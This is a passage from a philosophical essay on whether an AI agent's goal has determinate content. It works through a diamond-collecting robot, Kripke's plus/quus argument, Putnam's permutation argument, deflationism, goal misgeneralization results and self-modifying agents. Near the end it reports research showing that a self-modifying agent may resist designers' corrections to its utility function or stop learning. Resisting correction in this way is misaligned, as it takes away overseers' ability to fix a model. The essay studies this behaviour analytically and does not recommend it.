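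If the indeterminist is right about the robot, an agent can reason about its goal, rewrite it and act on the result even when the goal had no determinate content on the point in question. Reflection therefore doesn't show that goal content must be determinate, which was the strongest of the three conclusions someone might draw from it. The indeterminist can still say that content matters, because the robot's decision settles what its goal covers and so affects which stones it will look for. A deflationist will again count that decision as part of the mechanism.

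The claim that the absence of a fact shapes outcomes could also mislead, because the order of the stones and the robot's rule determine how the robot sorts them.

Jackman offers a weaker sense in which content might have to be determinate. He compares speakers to judges. If a town bans vehicles from its parks, the lawmakers may never have considered electric wheelchairs, and no lawmakers can anticipate every case. But a judge who gets a case they didn't anticipate has to decide it, and she treats her decision as what the law required. On Jackman's view, she has a practical commitment to giving the law an answer whenever a case comes up, and isn't describing a law that already had an answer for everything. A reflective agent could be committed in the same way to making its goal determinate as it goes along.

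Not everyone thinks people have such a commitment outside the courts. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*, another review of LaPorte's book, doubts that we constantly tend to make our concepts more precise, and sees no benefit in persuading people that birds are dinosaurs. The robot may not need to settle every case either. If the jeweler gives it a third box for doubtful stones, it can put the hybrids there and leave the question open.

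## Does prediction need a referent, or only the agent's dispositions?

Suppose the jeweler wants to predict how many moissanites will be in the robot's box by Friday. A realist would advise her to find out what "diamond" refers to in the robot's goal, while a deflationist would advise her to find out what the robot is disposed to do when it comes across a moissanite. Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) gives the best-known argument that dispositions can't settle what someone means, beginning with an addition problem.

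### Plus and quus

Kripke imagines someone who has never added numbers as large as 57. A friend asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A skeptic then suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, which Kripke calls "quus":

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

If she meant quus, she should have answered 5. Her past sums can't show that she didn't mean quus, because plus and quus give the same answer for every pair of numbers she has added.

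The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains that the skeptic grants her perfect memory and access to every fact about her mind and past behavior. If she still can't find anything that makes it true that she meant plus, the skeptic concludes that there is nothing to find, so what she meant is indeterminate, not just unknown to her. She might reply that she learned a general rule, such as putting two heaps together and counting the result. The skeptic will say that by "count" she may have meant something that matches counting only for small heaps.

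Kripke calls the skeptic's hypothesis "absolutely wild" and doesn't accept that nobody means anything, but he agrees with the skeptic that no fact about the woman alone determines what she means. The argument also applies to goals, since an action can accord with a desire as an answer accords with a rule. If every stone in the robot's training weighed less than 57 carats, its goal might have been either to collect diamonds or to collect diamonds below 57 carats and window glass above that weight.

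### Dispositions that run out, and dispositions to err

The obvious reply is that the woman was disposed to answer 125 before anyone asked her, and that disposition is inconsistent with quus even if her past sums fit it. Likewise, an engineer can rule out the goal about window glass by showing the robot a 60-carat diamond and seeing how it responds.

Kripke answers that dispositions are finite too. The skeptic can redefine quus so that it matches addition for all numbers small enough for the woman to add and gives 5 for larger ones. Simon Blackburn objects that ordinary dispositions extend further. A glass is disposed to break if someone strikes it on Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay before it got there. Paul Boghossian replies that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri without any change in its physical nature, whereas the woman would need something like a brain the size of the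 universe to add the largest numbers. With that brain she might also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but we wouldn't say she now has the potential to be world champion.

People are also disposed to make mistakes. Kripke's opponents have to account for someone like Smith, who never carries and so answers 28 to 19 + 19. If her dispositions determine what she means, she means a function for which 28 is the right answer, and she has made no mistake. Jared Warren (2020) tries to avoid this by counting only the answers people give in normal situations, when they are clearheaded. On his proposal, someone means addition if the share of her answers in those situations that are wrong approaches zero as the number of questions grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this also describes someone who means a quus-like function and keeps getting it wrong. To exclude her, Warren would have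 to define "normal" situations partly as ones in which the person means addition. His proposal also doesn't help with Smith if she forgets to carry when she is rested and sober.

Kripke's last objection is that someone's dispositions determine only what she will answer, not what she should answer if she wants to be faithful to what she means. Philosophers dispute whether meaning creates obligations in any strong sense, but few deny that it makes some answers correct and others incorrect.

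These are serious objections to the view that dispositions determine meaning, but they don't count against using dispositions to predict. Anyone who knows Smith's habits will expect her to answer 32 when asked for 27 + 15. Someone who reasons that she means addition and predicts 42 will be wrong. When numbers are too large for anyone to add, there will be no answer to predict.

The conclusion of the argument from reflection is about outcomes, so it requires that content determine what the agent will do. But Kripke's objections support only the claim that content determines what the agent should do by the standard of its own goal.

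A defender might say that the jeweler needs to know what the robot should do, because she has to decide how to repair it. A better instrument may fix a robot that keeps moissanites by mistake, but it won't change one that wants stones that pass the thermal tester. This is a good reason to care about the distinction between goals and errors. But the two robots would respond differently to a spectrometer, so the jeweler can find out which kind she has by giving the robot one.

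The engineer can't test everything, however. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) reply to the appeal to dispositions by asking how anyone knows that a system has a plus disposition rather than a quus disposition. After watching the robot sort 1,000 stones, the engineer still has to guess how it will treat the next one, and calling her guess a hypothesis about dispositions doesn't make it more reliable. Her evidence underdetermines what the robot will do, and learning the referent of "diamond" would solve this problem only if she also knew that the robot tracks that referent.

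### Shuffling three objects

Hilary Putnam's permutation argument extends the case for indeterminacy from odd functions like quus to ordinary objects, by assigning words to the wrong ones. Williams (2005), in *Eligibility and Inscrutability*, explains the argument with an interpretation on which "Billy" refers to the Taj Mahal and "Taj Mahal" refers to Billy. Changes to the predicates then cancel out the changes to the names.

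For example, suppose a world contains only a robot, a diamond and a piece of glass. Throughout the interpretation of the robot's language, we replace the robot with the diamond, the diamond with the glass, and the glass with the robot.

| Expression | Standard interpretation | Permuted interpretation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Robbie" | The robot | The diamond |
| "Stone A" | The diamond | The glass |
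| "Stone B" | The glass | The robot |
| "is a diamond" | Applies only to the diamond | Applies only to the glass |
| "keeps" | Holds only between the robot and the diamond, in that order | Holds only between the diamond and the glass, in that order |

"Stone A is a diamond" is true on both interpretations. On the standard one, "Stone A" refers to the diamond, and "is a diamond" applies to it. On the permuted one, "Stone A" refers to the glass, and "is a diamond" applies to the glass. "Robbie keeps Stone A" is also true on both. "Stone B is a diamond" is false on both, since on the permuted interpretation "Stone B" refers to the robot, and "is a diamond" doesn't apply to the robot.

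To see that this works for every sentence, let π be the permutation, r(n) the standard referent of a name n, and E(F) the set of things to which a predicate F applies on the standard interpretation. On the permuted interpretation, n refers to π(r(n)) and F applies to the things in π(E(F)), the set we get by applying π to everything in E(F). Because π never sends two objects to the same object,

π(r(n)) is in π(E(F)) exactly when r(n) is in E(F)

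So every simple sentence keeps its truth value, and the same reasoning covers predicates that relate two things, such as "keeps." Sentences built with "not," "and" and "or" keep theirs because they depend only on the truth values of their parts. Sentences with "something" and "everything" do too, because every object replaces exactly one object. "Something is a diamond" stays true, and "everything is a diamond" stays false. Three objects allow six permutations, including the one that leaves everything in place, and ten objects allow 3,628,800.

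None of this affects what the robot does. Its notes contain the same marks, its circuits process them in the same way, and its arm closes on the same stone. If the robot now swaps the diamond for the glass, "Robbie keeps Stone A" becomes false on both the standard interpretation and the permuted one, where "keeps" now holds between the diamond and the robot. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism*, Putnam's own example defines "cat\*" and "mat\*" so that cherries are cats\* and trees are mats\* in the actual world, but "a cat is on a mat" and "a cat\* is on a mat\*" have the same truth value in every possible world.

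Putnam's permutation is the clearest case of a difference in reference that makes no difference to behavior. The permuted goal is satisfied in exactly the same situations as the original, whereas the jeweler's lattice and ledger goals differ on whether the glass with the forged entry satisfies them. So Putnam's argument shows that what individual words refer to may not affect behavior, but it doesn't show this about the conditions for satisfying a whole goal. A defender of the argument from reflection would do better to appeal to those conditions than to reference. She would still have to explain why they determine what the robot will do as well as what would count as its success.

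The argument proves that reference is indeterminate only if nothing but the truth values of sentences constrains reference. Williams directs it at theories on which the right assignment of meanings is the one that best accounts for facts about whole sentences, and he doesn't think it refutes theories that explain reference by causes. According to PhilPapers' *The Model Theoretic Argument*, Putnam used the argument to reduce a strong form of realism about the world to absurdity, and did not accept radical indeterminacy.

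Putnam argued that any further constraint, such as that "diamond" must refer to whatever causes people to use it, is just more theory. We can add the sentence "diamonds cause people to say 'diamond'" to everything else we believe, and then permute the interpretation of "cause" along with the rest. Lewis (1984) replies in *Putnam's Paradox* that an interpretation has to conform to the constraint, rather than make our description of the constraint come true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most philosophers seem to side with Lewis, though it treats newer versions of Putnam's argument as an open question. The robot will pick up the same stone whichever side is right.

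### Lewis's natural properties

Lewis's favorite constraint is that some things and classes are more "eligible" than others to be what words refer to, because their boundaries follow real similarities and differences in nature. The class of silver things is more eligible than the class of metal things, which is more eligible than the class of green things. The class of "grue" things, which are green before a certain date and blue after it, is less eligible still. The best interpretation of a language balances the eligibility of the referents against the truth of its speakers' beliefs.

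The same idea gives Lewis an answer to Kripke's skeptic. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), he writes that "quadding is worse by a disjunction" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Someone who adds does the same thing with all numbers, but quadding means switching to something else when the numbers are large. If nothing in the woman amounts to an intention to switch, she intends addition.

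Boghossian doubts that mathematical functions can be more or less natural in the sense in which green is more natural than grue. Philosophers also disagree about what Lewis's theory was. *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, by Weatherson, describes an "orthodox" interpretation on which a predicate means the most natural property that is roughly consistent with how people use it. Wolfgang Schwarz has argued that this is a misreading. Lewis did not expect naturalness to remove all indeterminacy. He accepts moderate indeterminacy, in which the rival interpretations have much in common, as in Field's example of Newtonian "mass", and objects only to radical indeterminacy.

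Suppose the orthodox interpretation is right and naturalness favors "carbon in a diamond lattice" over "has an entry in the ledger." Naturalness may also favor the first description over "carbon in a diamond lattice that formed underground," which adds a condition about a stone's history. If so, the goal would cover lab-grown diamonds, even though the robot's training left open whether it did.

Suppose two engineers open up the robot and find that it checks only the ledger. Both predict that it will reject the lab-grown diamond, which has no entry, and keep the glass with the forged entry. One of them then reads Lewis and decides that the robot's goal was about lattices all along. She can now call both verdicts mistakes, but she has no reason to change her predictions, since changing them would make both wrong.

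Naturalness might still help an engineer who can't inspect the robot's internals. If learning systems like hers tend to pick up natural properties, she should bet on the lattice. But that tendency would be a fact about how training shapes mechanisms, and she could use it without any theory of reference.

Williams argues that Lewis's constraint can even give the wrong result. If the world is complex enough and a language simple enough, the most eligible interpretation may determinately assign words to the wrong things. If that happened to the robot's language, its goal would have determinate content, but that content would not help predict what the robot did.

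### A determinate referent and a predictable verdict

Whether a goal has a determinate referent is a separate question from whether the agent's dispositions settle its verdicts. Here, dispositions settle a verdict if how the robot is built and what it encounters leave only one possible outcome. They leave the verdict open if, for example, the robot keeps a stone only when a Geiger counter clicks in the next second, and nothing beforehand determines whether it will click.

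| | Dispositions settle the verdict | Dispositions leave the verdict open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Referent determinate** | The goal is about diamond lattices. The robot trusts its thermal tester completely and keeps a moissanite. | The goal is about diamond lattices. The robot's instruments can't identify a stone, so it consults the Geiger counter. |
| **Referent not determinate** | Nothing settles whether the goal covers lab-grown diamonds. The robot rejects every stone with traces of laboratory growth. | Nothing settles whether the goal covers lab-grown diamonds. The robot finds no reason to prefer either answer, so it consults the Geiger counter. |

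A goal can have a determinate referent without a settled verdict, as with the unidentified stone, and a verdict can be settled without a determinate referent on that point, as with the robot that rejects all laboratory growth. An observer who knows the mechanism can predict the verdict exactly in both cases on the left, where it is settled. In both cases on the right she can only give a probability, such as 50 percent if the counter clicks in half of all seconds. She doesn't need to know which row the robot belongs in, that is, whether its goal has a determinate referent.

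Someone who identifies reference with dispositions will reject this table. On their view, "diamond" refers to whatever the robot is disposed to keep, so a robot that keeps moissanites has a goal that covers them. But this view counts the robot's error and Smith's as successes, which is a good reason to reject it. A deflationist like Egan can treat the upper row as true relative to a gloss and use only the columns.

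A goal's referent and the robot's dispositions may be correlated even if neither implies the other. The jeweler's rewards helped build the robot's circuits, and on some theories the same history gives its goal a referent. If so, the referent will often be good evidence of what the robot will do, much as Williamson's burglar is more likely to keep searching if he knows about the diamond.

### Agents that learned something else

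A training record may not fully reveal an agent's dispositions. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still handled the obstacles skillfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. It did this less often when they had placed the coin randomly in even a small share of the training levels.

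They also trained an agent to collect keys and open chests, rewarding it only for opening chests. In training there were more chests than keys, so every key was useful. In test levels with more keys than chests, the agent kept collecting keys it couldn't use.

These results show underdetermination. The training record wasn't enough to determine whether the CoinRun agent would follow the coin, but researchers found out by moving it. The results leave more room for argument about the content of the agent's goal. Perhaps the agent wanted the coin and believed that coins are always on the right. That is hard to reconcile with its running past a coin in plain view, but a defender of this interpretation could add that the agent didn't recognize the coin there. Further tests might make that explanation less plausible, so even the disagreement about content could be due to missing evidence.

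In 2025, Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried to train such failures away using an adversary that picks mazes. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to predict them.

### A quus of its own

*How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (He and Wu, 2027) explains why some learners end up with quus-like rules. It compares two learners trained to repeat a string of symbols backwards. One stores each symbol under a label for its position, such as "position 12." If its training strings had at most 40 symbols, it has never used the label "position 41," and nothing in its training determines what it will do there. The other moves a counter up one step for each symbol it hears. To answer, it recalls the symbol it heard when the counter last had its current value, then moves the counter down one step. It uses the counter's values only to check whether two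 of them match.

He and Wu call a quantity a "coordinate" if it keeps taking new values as inputs get longer, as positions, counts and times do. They call it a "coincidence" if it records only whether two things are the same, so that it has the same two possible values at any input length. They prove that a learner that reads a coordinate while it answers has a twin that behaves identically in every situation the learner's training produces, but differently on some longer input. They construct the twin by changing the learner's answers only where the coordinate takes a value that never occurred in training.

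A learner that reads only coincidences, and has finitely many symbols, internal states and records, can encounter only finitely many situations and so can follow only finitely many rules. Each wrong rule fails on some input of finite length, so there is a length by which every wrong rule has failed at least once. Any such learner that is correct on all inputs up to that length is correct on every input its memory can hold. The backwards-repeating procedure has only eight situations, all of which occur in strings of two symbols. All the situations in the binary addition procedure occur by length nine.

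The experiments fit this account. A Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, learned to reverse strings of 40 symbols without error but did no better than chance by length 50. He and Wu also built a memory out of cycles, like the hands of several clocks, and trained only the controller that moves them. After they trained it on strings of at most five symbols and then added larger cycles, the system reversed a string of a million symbols without error. This success depended a lot on the designers' choice of memory. A more flexible controller can still fit short inputs by counting them and changing its answers past a certain count, which He and Wu call "a quus of its own."

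They think that a learner of the right kind answers Kripke's skeptic, because its finite disposition covers numbers it has never met. This is a real advance on the problem about large numbers. The system separates a learned rule from the size of its memory, so an engineer can enlarge the memory and leave the rule alone. With Blackburn's suggestion, by contrast, we had to imagine a person with an impossible brain. But any actual machine still runs out. If its cycles can distinguish L moments, He and Wu calculate that its accuracy on a random string of n zeros and ones, where n is greater than L, will be

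(L + ½(n − L)) / n

With L = 12 and n = 24, the learner will get 75 percent of the symbols right. The skeptic will ask what makes the other 25 percent errors rather than correct answers under a rule that changes at 12. The theorem doesn't answer that question. It addresses whether a learner's finite training determines its rule, in the sense of what it will do.

For prediction, their most useful suggestion is a test that needs only short inputs. If we add the same amount to every counter value, or to the learner's count of its steps, a learner that reads only coincidences will give the same answers as before. If the answers change, the learner reads a coordinate and may go wrong on longer inputs. An engineer could test the collector in a similar way by renumbering all the ledger pages and checking whether it keeps the same stones.

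### Longer sums for language models

Barman and colleagues apply Kripke's argument to language models. They point out that success on a finite set of examples doesn't establish that a model has acquired the rule that governs further cases. To illustrate this, they test models on addition with longer numbers than the models saw in training. Accuracy is close to perfect at the training lengths and collapses beyond them. They review six remedies from earlier research. Many extend the range of successful addition, but none eliminates the collapse.

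They think a model that had really acquired the rule would get worse gradually, as its memory or numerical precision ran short, and they see the sudden collapse as what we should expect from the plus/quus problem. But Kripke's skeptic doesn't predict a collapse, and could raise the same doubt about a model that added correctly at every length anyone tried. The collapse is better evidence about the model's mechanism, and He and Wu's learner that looks up positions shows one way it could happen.

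The scoring may also exaggerate how sudden the collapse is, because one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong. If a model gets each digit right 99 percent of the time, independently of the others, it will get 82 percent of 20-digit answers right. If its accuracy per digit falls to 90 percent, it will get only 12 percent right.

Barman and colleagues propose testing separately whether a model can state a general rule and whether it can apply one. They take 214 word problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, and pair each with a variant that has the same structure but a different story and numbers. The model must write the general function behind the original problem and then apply it to the numbers in the variant. They also test whether a model can keep applying a fixed procedure as the number of steps increases.

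This distinction also makes sense for the collector, which might write "carbon in a diamond lattice" in its notes and still keep moissanites. But the new tests are also finite, so they can't satisfy the skeptic either. They can reveal dispositions that ordinary benchmarks miss, which reduces underdetermination but doesn't help settle whether the goal's content is indeterminate.

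## What happens when the agent asks what its own goal means

An engineer can predict the collector's verdicts without deciding what "diamond" refers to. But the collector has to reach those verdicts itself, and it may try to do so by asking what its goal means. Some deflationists think this question is really about stones, although it looks like one about reference.

### From the word to the stone

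Hartry Field and the philosopher Paul Horwich both defend deflationary accounts of truth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deflationism About Truth* (1997), Field's account from 1994 rests on a schema:

"p" is true if and only if p

Any sentence can replace p, so "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. Philosophers call this disquotation, because calling a sentence true amounts to removing its quotation marks and asserting it. For a speaker who understands the sentence, the word "true" adds no content. We need the word mainly to generalize, as when someone says "Everything Smith says is true" without listing what Smith says. Horwich applies a similar schema to propositions, which are what sentences express, but he also thinks we need the word mainly to generalize.

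Both philosophers treat reference in the same way, as Båve explains in *A Deflationary Theory of Reference*. "Aristotle" refers to Aristotle, and a theory of reference has little to add beyond such instances. Similarly, a general word like "diamond" applies to a stone if and only if the stone is a diamond. So when the collector wonders whether "diamond" applies to the stone in its hand, it can drop the quotation marks and ask whether the stone is a diamond. It can answer that question by testing the stone with a spectrometer and doesn't need a theory of reference to do so.

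This fits the self-correcting collector well. It gave up its thermal tester because it learned about moissanite and blue diamonds, without having to learn anything about the word "diamond."

Disquotation helps only if the robot already accepts "collect diamonds" as a statement of its goal. The robot can study stones to learn whether something is a diamond, but not to learn whether diamonds are its goal. It could become an expert on diamonds and still conclude that its training had given it a drive for ledger entries.

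### Words that have changed, and goals without words

Suppose the robot's concept of diamond leaves open whether a lab-grown stone counts. Then, for such a stone, the question "Does 'diamond' apply to this?" has no settled answer. Neither does "Is this a diamond?", because it uses the same unsettled concept.

Disquotation also works only for words as the robot uses them now. Båve discusses whether "water" in the 17th century referred only to the liquid in our lakes, which is H₂O, or to anything with the same observable features, including an imaginary liquid with a different chemical makeup. On Båve's deflationary theory, saying that those speakers referred to H₂O is a generalization about what they used the word to say. We would have to find out what they were saying, and Båve thinks that even a complete theory of reference would not tell us.

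The robot can face the same problem with its own notes. Suppose it wrote "collect diamonds" a year ago, then studied chemistry, and now uses "diamond" strictly for carbon in a certain lattice. It can't discover what the word covered last year by asking which stones are diamonds in its present sense. Horwich handles foreign words by adding a principle that a word and its correct translation refer to the same things. But to use that principle, the robot would already have to know whether its new word correctly translates its old one, which is what it wants to find out.

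A goal that exists only in a network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, is even harder to interpret. Suppose the robot has no notes, and an engineer shows it that a pattern of activity appears whenever it keeps a stone. The pattern contains no words, so the robot can't state its goal by removing quotation marks. It could translate the pattern as "diamond" or as "passes the tester" and then investigate stones, but its choice of translation would already determine whether it should keep moissanite.

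The philosopher William Gamester argues that deflationists about truth have to explain meaning and content without appealing to truth conditions. Such an explanation of the pattern in the network might describe what switches it on and what it makes the arm do. The robot could learn from this which stones it is disposed to keep, but not which of those verdicts are mistakes. A realist will think the explanation is incomplete. Egan could answer that the robot may now choose a gloss, as any other describer may.

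### Two collectors with different theories of reference

Two robot collectors could receive identical training, down to the order of the stones, and both have "collect diamonds" in their notes, but then read different philosophy books. Robot K might come to believe that "diamond" refers to whatever *kind* its samples belonged to. Robot T might come to believe the word refers to whatever passes the usual *test*, which in its experience is done with a thermal tester.

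| New stone | Robot K | Robot T |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mined diamond that passes the tester | Keep | Keep |
| Moissanite that passes the tester | Reject | Keep |
| Mined diamond whose lacquer coating makes it fail the tester | Keep | Reject |

Their plans also diverge. Robot K has a reason to buy a spectrometer and study the crystal structure of its training stones. Robot T has no use for a spectrometer, but it has a reason to protect its tester, and it may fill its box with moissanite if that is cheap. The two robots would have matched the lattice and tester columns, respectively, of the original table of candidate goals, even though their training gave them the same sentence and the same habits.

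Robot K's book still doesn't settle whether lab-grown stones count, because the robot's samples belonged both to the kind *diamond* and to the narrower kind *mined diamond*.

We can make these forecasts without knowing which book is correct. Robot T keeps the moissanite whether its own theory of reference is true, Robot K's is true, or Horwich is right that reference has no underlying nature for a theory to describe. A theory of reference affects an agent's behavior if the agent believes it, whether or not it is true.

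A deflationist can accept this, and disquotation helps to explain it. Robot T can reason as follows:

1. "Diamond" applies to a stone if and only if the stone passes the tester.
2. "Diamond" applies to a stone if and only if the stone is a diamond.
3. So a stone is a diamond if and only if it passes the tester.

The claim about the tester comes from the book, and the next line comes from disquotation. The conclusion is about stones, and any gemologist would reject it. Robot T could also reason in the other direction: if it learned from a gemologist that moissanite passes the tester but isn't diamond, it could conclude that its book was wrong about reference. Which way it reasons depends on whether it trusts the philosopher or the gemologist more, and an engineer could find that out without having a view about reference.

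### Whether the truth about reference can guide an agent

A realist can reply that the robots want their theories of reference to be true. A good inquirer's beliefs respond to the facts. If Robot K's theory is true, Robot T should eventually discover this and throw out its moissanite, so the truth about reference would affect what ends up in the box.

Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default*, makes a similar suggestion about AI systems in general. He mostly uses "top-level goals" to mean whatever a system decides to regard as its top-level goals, but he allows that there may be a deeper truth about what a system's goals are, given how it works. To the extent that there is, he thinks we might be able to predict what a highly intelligent system would conclude about itself.

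The deflationist will ask what evidence could change Robot T's mind. The robot might learn more about the crystals in its training set, how jewelers talk, or what caused its rewards. Most realists think reference depends on facts like these. If so, we can't change the referent while holding all of them fixed to see whether the robot notices. The deflationist concludes that the robot responds to its history and other people's usage, and that reference has no further influence.

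This answer may prove less than the deflationist wants. A thermometer responds to heat by responding to the motion of molecules. Likewise, if reference consists in certain facts about history and usage, a robot that responds to those facts responds to reference. The disagreement is then about whether those facts make up one relation worth singling out. Either way, we can predict what Robot T will do from the facts.

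The realist may also say that truth explains success. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mary wants to go to a party and believes that it is at 1001 Northside Avenue. If her belief is true, she will probably get there. A deflationist can explain her success by saying that she believes the party is at that address, and it is. The word "true" is useful for covering every address she might have had in mind. Likewise, "the collector succeeds if its beliefs about its stones are true" summarizes a long list of claims like "the collector succeeds if it believes stone 12 is a diamond and stone 12 is a diamond."

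Several philosophers think this strategy fails in some cases. Gamester has argued that it can't distinguish coincidental success from other success, though the encyclopedia entry questions whether only the deflationist's opponents can draw that distinction. Heck's *Against Disquotation* argues that a standard deflationary strategy fails when psychologists cite false beliefs to explain why someone's behavior failed. These objections matter for explaining why Robot T disappoints the jeweler, but they have less bearing on whether we can predict that it will keep the moissanite.

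There is also a practical reason to doubt that the two robots would converge on the truth. A robot with a false belief about how well moissanite conducts heat will eventually get a reading it didn't expect. But it's hard to say what reading would surprise Robot T about reference. It expects "diamond" to apply to stones that pass the tester, and every stone it keeps does pass. Other speakers may object, but Robot T can decide they are misusing the word. Philosophers who share nearly all the relevant evidence still disagree about reference, so even a realist should hesitate to predict that a capable machine would settle on the right theory.

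### A description that changes what it describes

A biologist's interpretation of a frog's behavior doesn't change how the frog behaves. But when the collecting robot writes down what it thinks its own goal is, it may consult that description the next time it finds a stone. If it does, the description becomes one of the causes of its behavior.

Suppose the robot's network gives every stone a score between 0 and 1, and the robot keeps stones that score above 0.5. Lab-grown diamonds score 0.4, so it would reject them. One evening it looks over its record and writes, "I collect diamonds of any origin." This is a poor description of what it has been disposed to do. But from then on it follows the sentence, and each verdict also trains the network by moving the score for lab-grown diamonds a tenth of the way toward 1 for a stone it keeps, or toward 0 for one it rejects. After n such stones, the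 score is

1 − 0.6 × 0.9ⁿ

After two stones, the score is 0.514, so the network would now keep lab-grown diamonds even if someone erased the notes. After ten, it is about 0.79. If the robot had instead written "I collect mined diamonds," the score after ten stones would have been 0.4 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.14.

The sentence about diamonds of any origin became accurate because the robot acted on it. People sometimes make descriptions of themselves accurate in a similar way. A man who decides he is punctual may therefore set two alarms, and after a few months his friends may agree with him. Benson-Tilsen hypothesizes that people adopt the purposes they read into their own past, which is one way this process could begin.

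Egan's distinction between vehicle and content still applies. The written sentence is a vehicle, and it affects the robot's arm through the circuits that read it. A realist may point out that the robot would have behaved the same way if it had written the sentence in French, and that the English and French sentences have only their meaning in common. The deflationist will answer that the robot's reading routine connects both sentences to the same actions. If the robot read French badly, the French sentence would have different effects, whatever it meant.

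Self-description creates a difficulty for Egan's account of how theorists choose a gloss. A biologist describing a frog can choose *fly* over *frog food* because it suits her purposes. But when the robot describes itself, its purposes include the goal it is trying to describe. If that goal doesn't settle whether lab-grown diamonds count, consulting it won't help the robot choose between "diamonds of any origin" and "mined diamonds." The robot has to rely on something else, such as the jeweler's wishes, a preference for short sentences or the last book it read.

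### Judging a new goal by the current one

We might expect an agent that can rewrite its goal to judge each proposed goal by its current one. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) prove in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that, under certain conditions, judging goals this way makes self-modification harmless.

In their model, an agent takes an action, receives a percept (whatever its sensors report), takes another action, and so on. A history is the sequence of actions and percepts so far. A utility function u gives each history a number from 0 to 1, and the agent cares about the total

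u(h₁) + γu(h₂) + γ²u(h₃) + …

where hₜ is the history at step t, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less. To allow self-modification, Everitt and colleagues give each action two parts: something the agent does in the world, and the utility function it will have at the next step. They also study a version in which the agent chooses its next policy, meaning its rule for selecting actions.

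Their example is an agent that plays chess by typing moves and receives a reward for winning. The text interface has a bug that lets the agent type a command to change its utility function to one that always returns 1. Whether it types that command depends on how it evaluates the future.

| Type of agent | Utility function it uses to judge the future | What it assumes about its later actions | What it does about the bug |
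| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hedonistic | The one it will have at each later step | Makes no difference to the result | Types the command |
| Ignorant | Its current one | Its current policy will choose them | Has no preference, so may type it |
| Realistic | Its current one | The policy it will have after any change will choose them | Leaves its utility function alone |

Typing the command guarantees the hedonistic agent the highest possible total, 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9. The ignorant agent doesn't take into account that a change would affect its later moves. The realistic agent foresees that, with constant utility, it would have no reason to play well and so would win fewer games, which is worse by its present standard.

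Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every later policy it adopts will choose actions that are just as good by the original utility function. The proof assumes that utility and the agent's beliefs about the world don't depend on which modifications it has made, and that the agent knows how its actions will modify it. The result covers only situations the agent reaches. It doesn't rule out the agent tampering with the chessboard program, which would change its percepts but not its utility function.

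The difference between hedonistic and realistic agents bears on disquotation. Båve objects that the simple disquotational schema makes two sentences equivalent when they differ in truth. "If we had used 'grass' differently, grass might have been white" is clearly false, but "If we had used 'grass' differently, 'Grass is white' might have been true" is clearly correct, since we might have used "grass" for snow.

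This is a good objection to the schema as an account of the ordinary word "true," but the same feature could keep the collector from meeting its goal by redefining a word. Suppose the robot wants to make the sentence "My box is full of diamonds" true. It could make the sentence true in the ordinary sense by redefining "diamond" to cover glass. To make it true in the purely disquotational sense, the robot would have to fill the box with diamonds, because the word keeps its present use even when the robot imagines using it differently. A realistic agent likewise keeps its present standard when it imagines having another.

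### A utility function that already covers every case

The realistic agent needs a present standard that applies to the futures it is comparing. Everitt and colleagues assume it has one by using a utility function that gives a number to every possible history, so their agent never encounters a stone that its goal leaves undecided.

Suppose the collector is choosing between two ways to rewrite "collect diamonds." If it writes "collect mined diamonds," it expects to find 100 of them in the next year. If it writes "collect diamonds of any origin," it expects to spend some of that year at a laboratory and get 80 mined diamonds and 60 lab-grown ones. Suppose also that, by its current goal, a mined diamond is worth 1 and a lab-grown one is worth v. The totals are then 100 for the narrower sentence and 80 + 60v for the wider one.

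The wider sentence is better if v is more than one third. If v is 1, it wins by 140 to 100, and if v is 0, it loses by 80 to 100. Training on mined diamonds alone doesn't determine v. Telling the robot to judge the change by its current goal therefore doesn't help, because it wanted to rewrite that goal to settle how much lab-grown diamonds are worth. A translation procedure like de Blanc's might supply a fraction such as 0.496, which would favor the wider sentence by about 110 to 100, but that result would come from the procedure rather than from the current goal.

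A designer could avoid the gap by scoring sensor readings. This would fit the model of Everitt and colleagues, but it would be open to de Blanc's objection to goals about signals.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that self-modification causes problems even when the utility function is complete. If the designers specified the function badly and try to correct it, a realistic agent will resist. If they intended the function to change as the agent learned more about what people value, the agent may modify itself to stop learning. For example, a diamond collector built this way might refuse to refine its idea of a diamond.

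Häggström (2021) defends the same principle for the paperclip maximizer in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. If the maximizer considers adopting the goal of preserving ecosystems, it will ask which goal leads to more paperclips, and will usually keep its own. But the principle can also lead it to change its goal. Häggström imagines a more powerful AI that promises to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the maximizer changes its goal, and threatens to destroy all the paperclips it finds otherwise. Judged by its current goal, the maximizer should agree to the change, because that leads to more paperclips.

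The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a very intelligent machine couldn't simply recognize that ecosystems are worthier than paperclips. Häggström answered that the machine's real goal would then have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. This answer recalls the puzzle that Petersen traces to Hume. Häggström later conceded that his answer had "a bit of circularity", because it assumes that stable final goals are possible.

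The answer also makes the principle hard to test. Whatever the machine does, we can describe its original goal afterward in a way that fits what it did. To predict whether it will change its goal, we would have to know how it responds to arguments about what is worthwhile.

### An assistant that asks why it follows instructions

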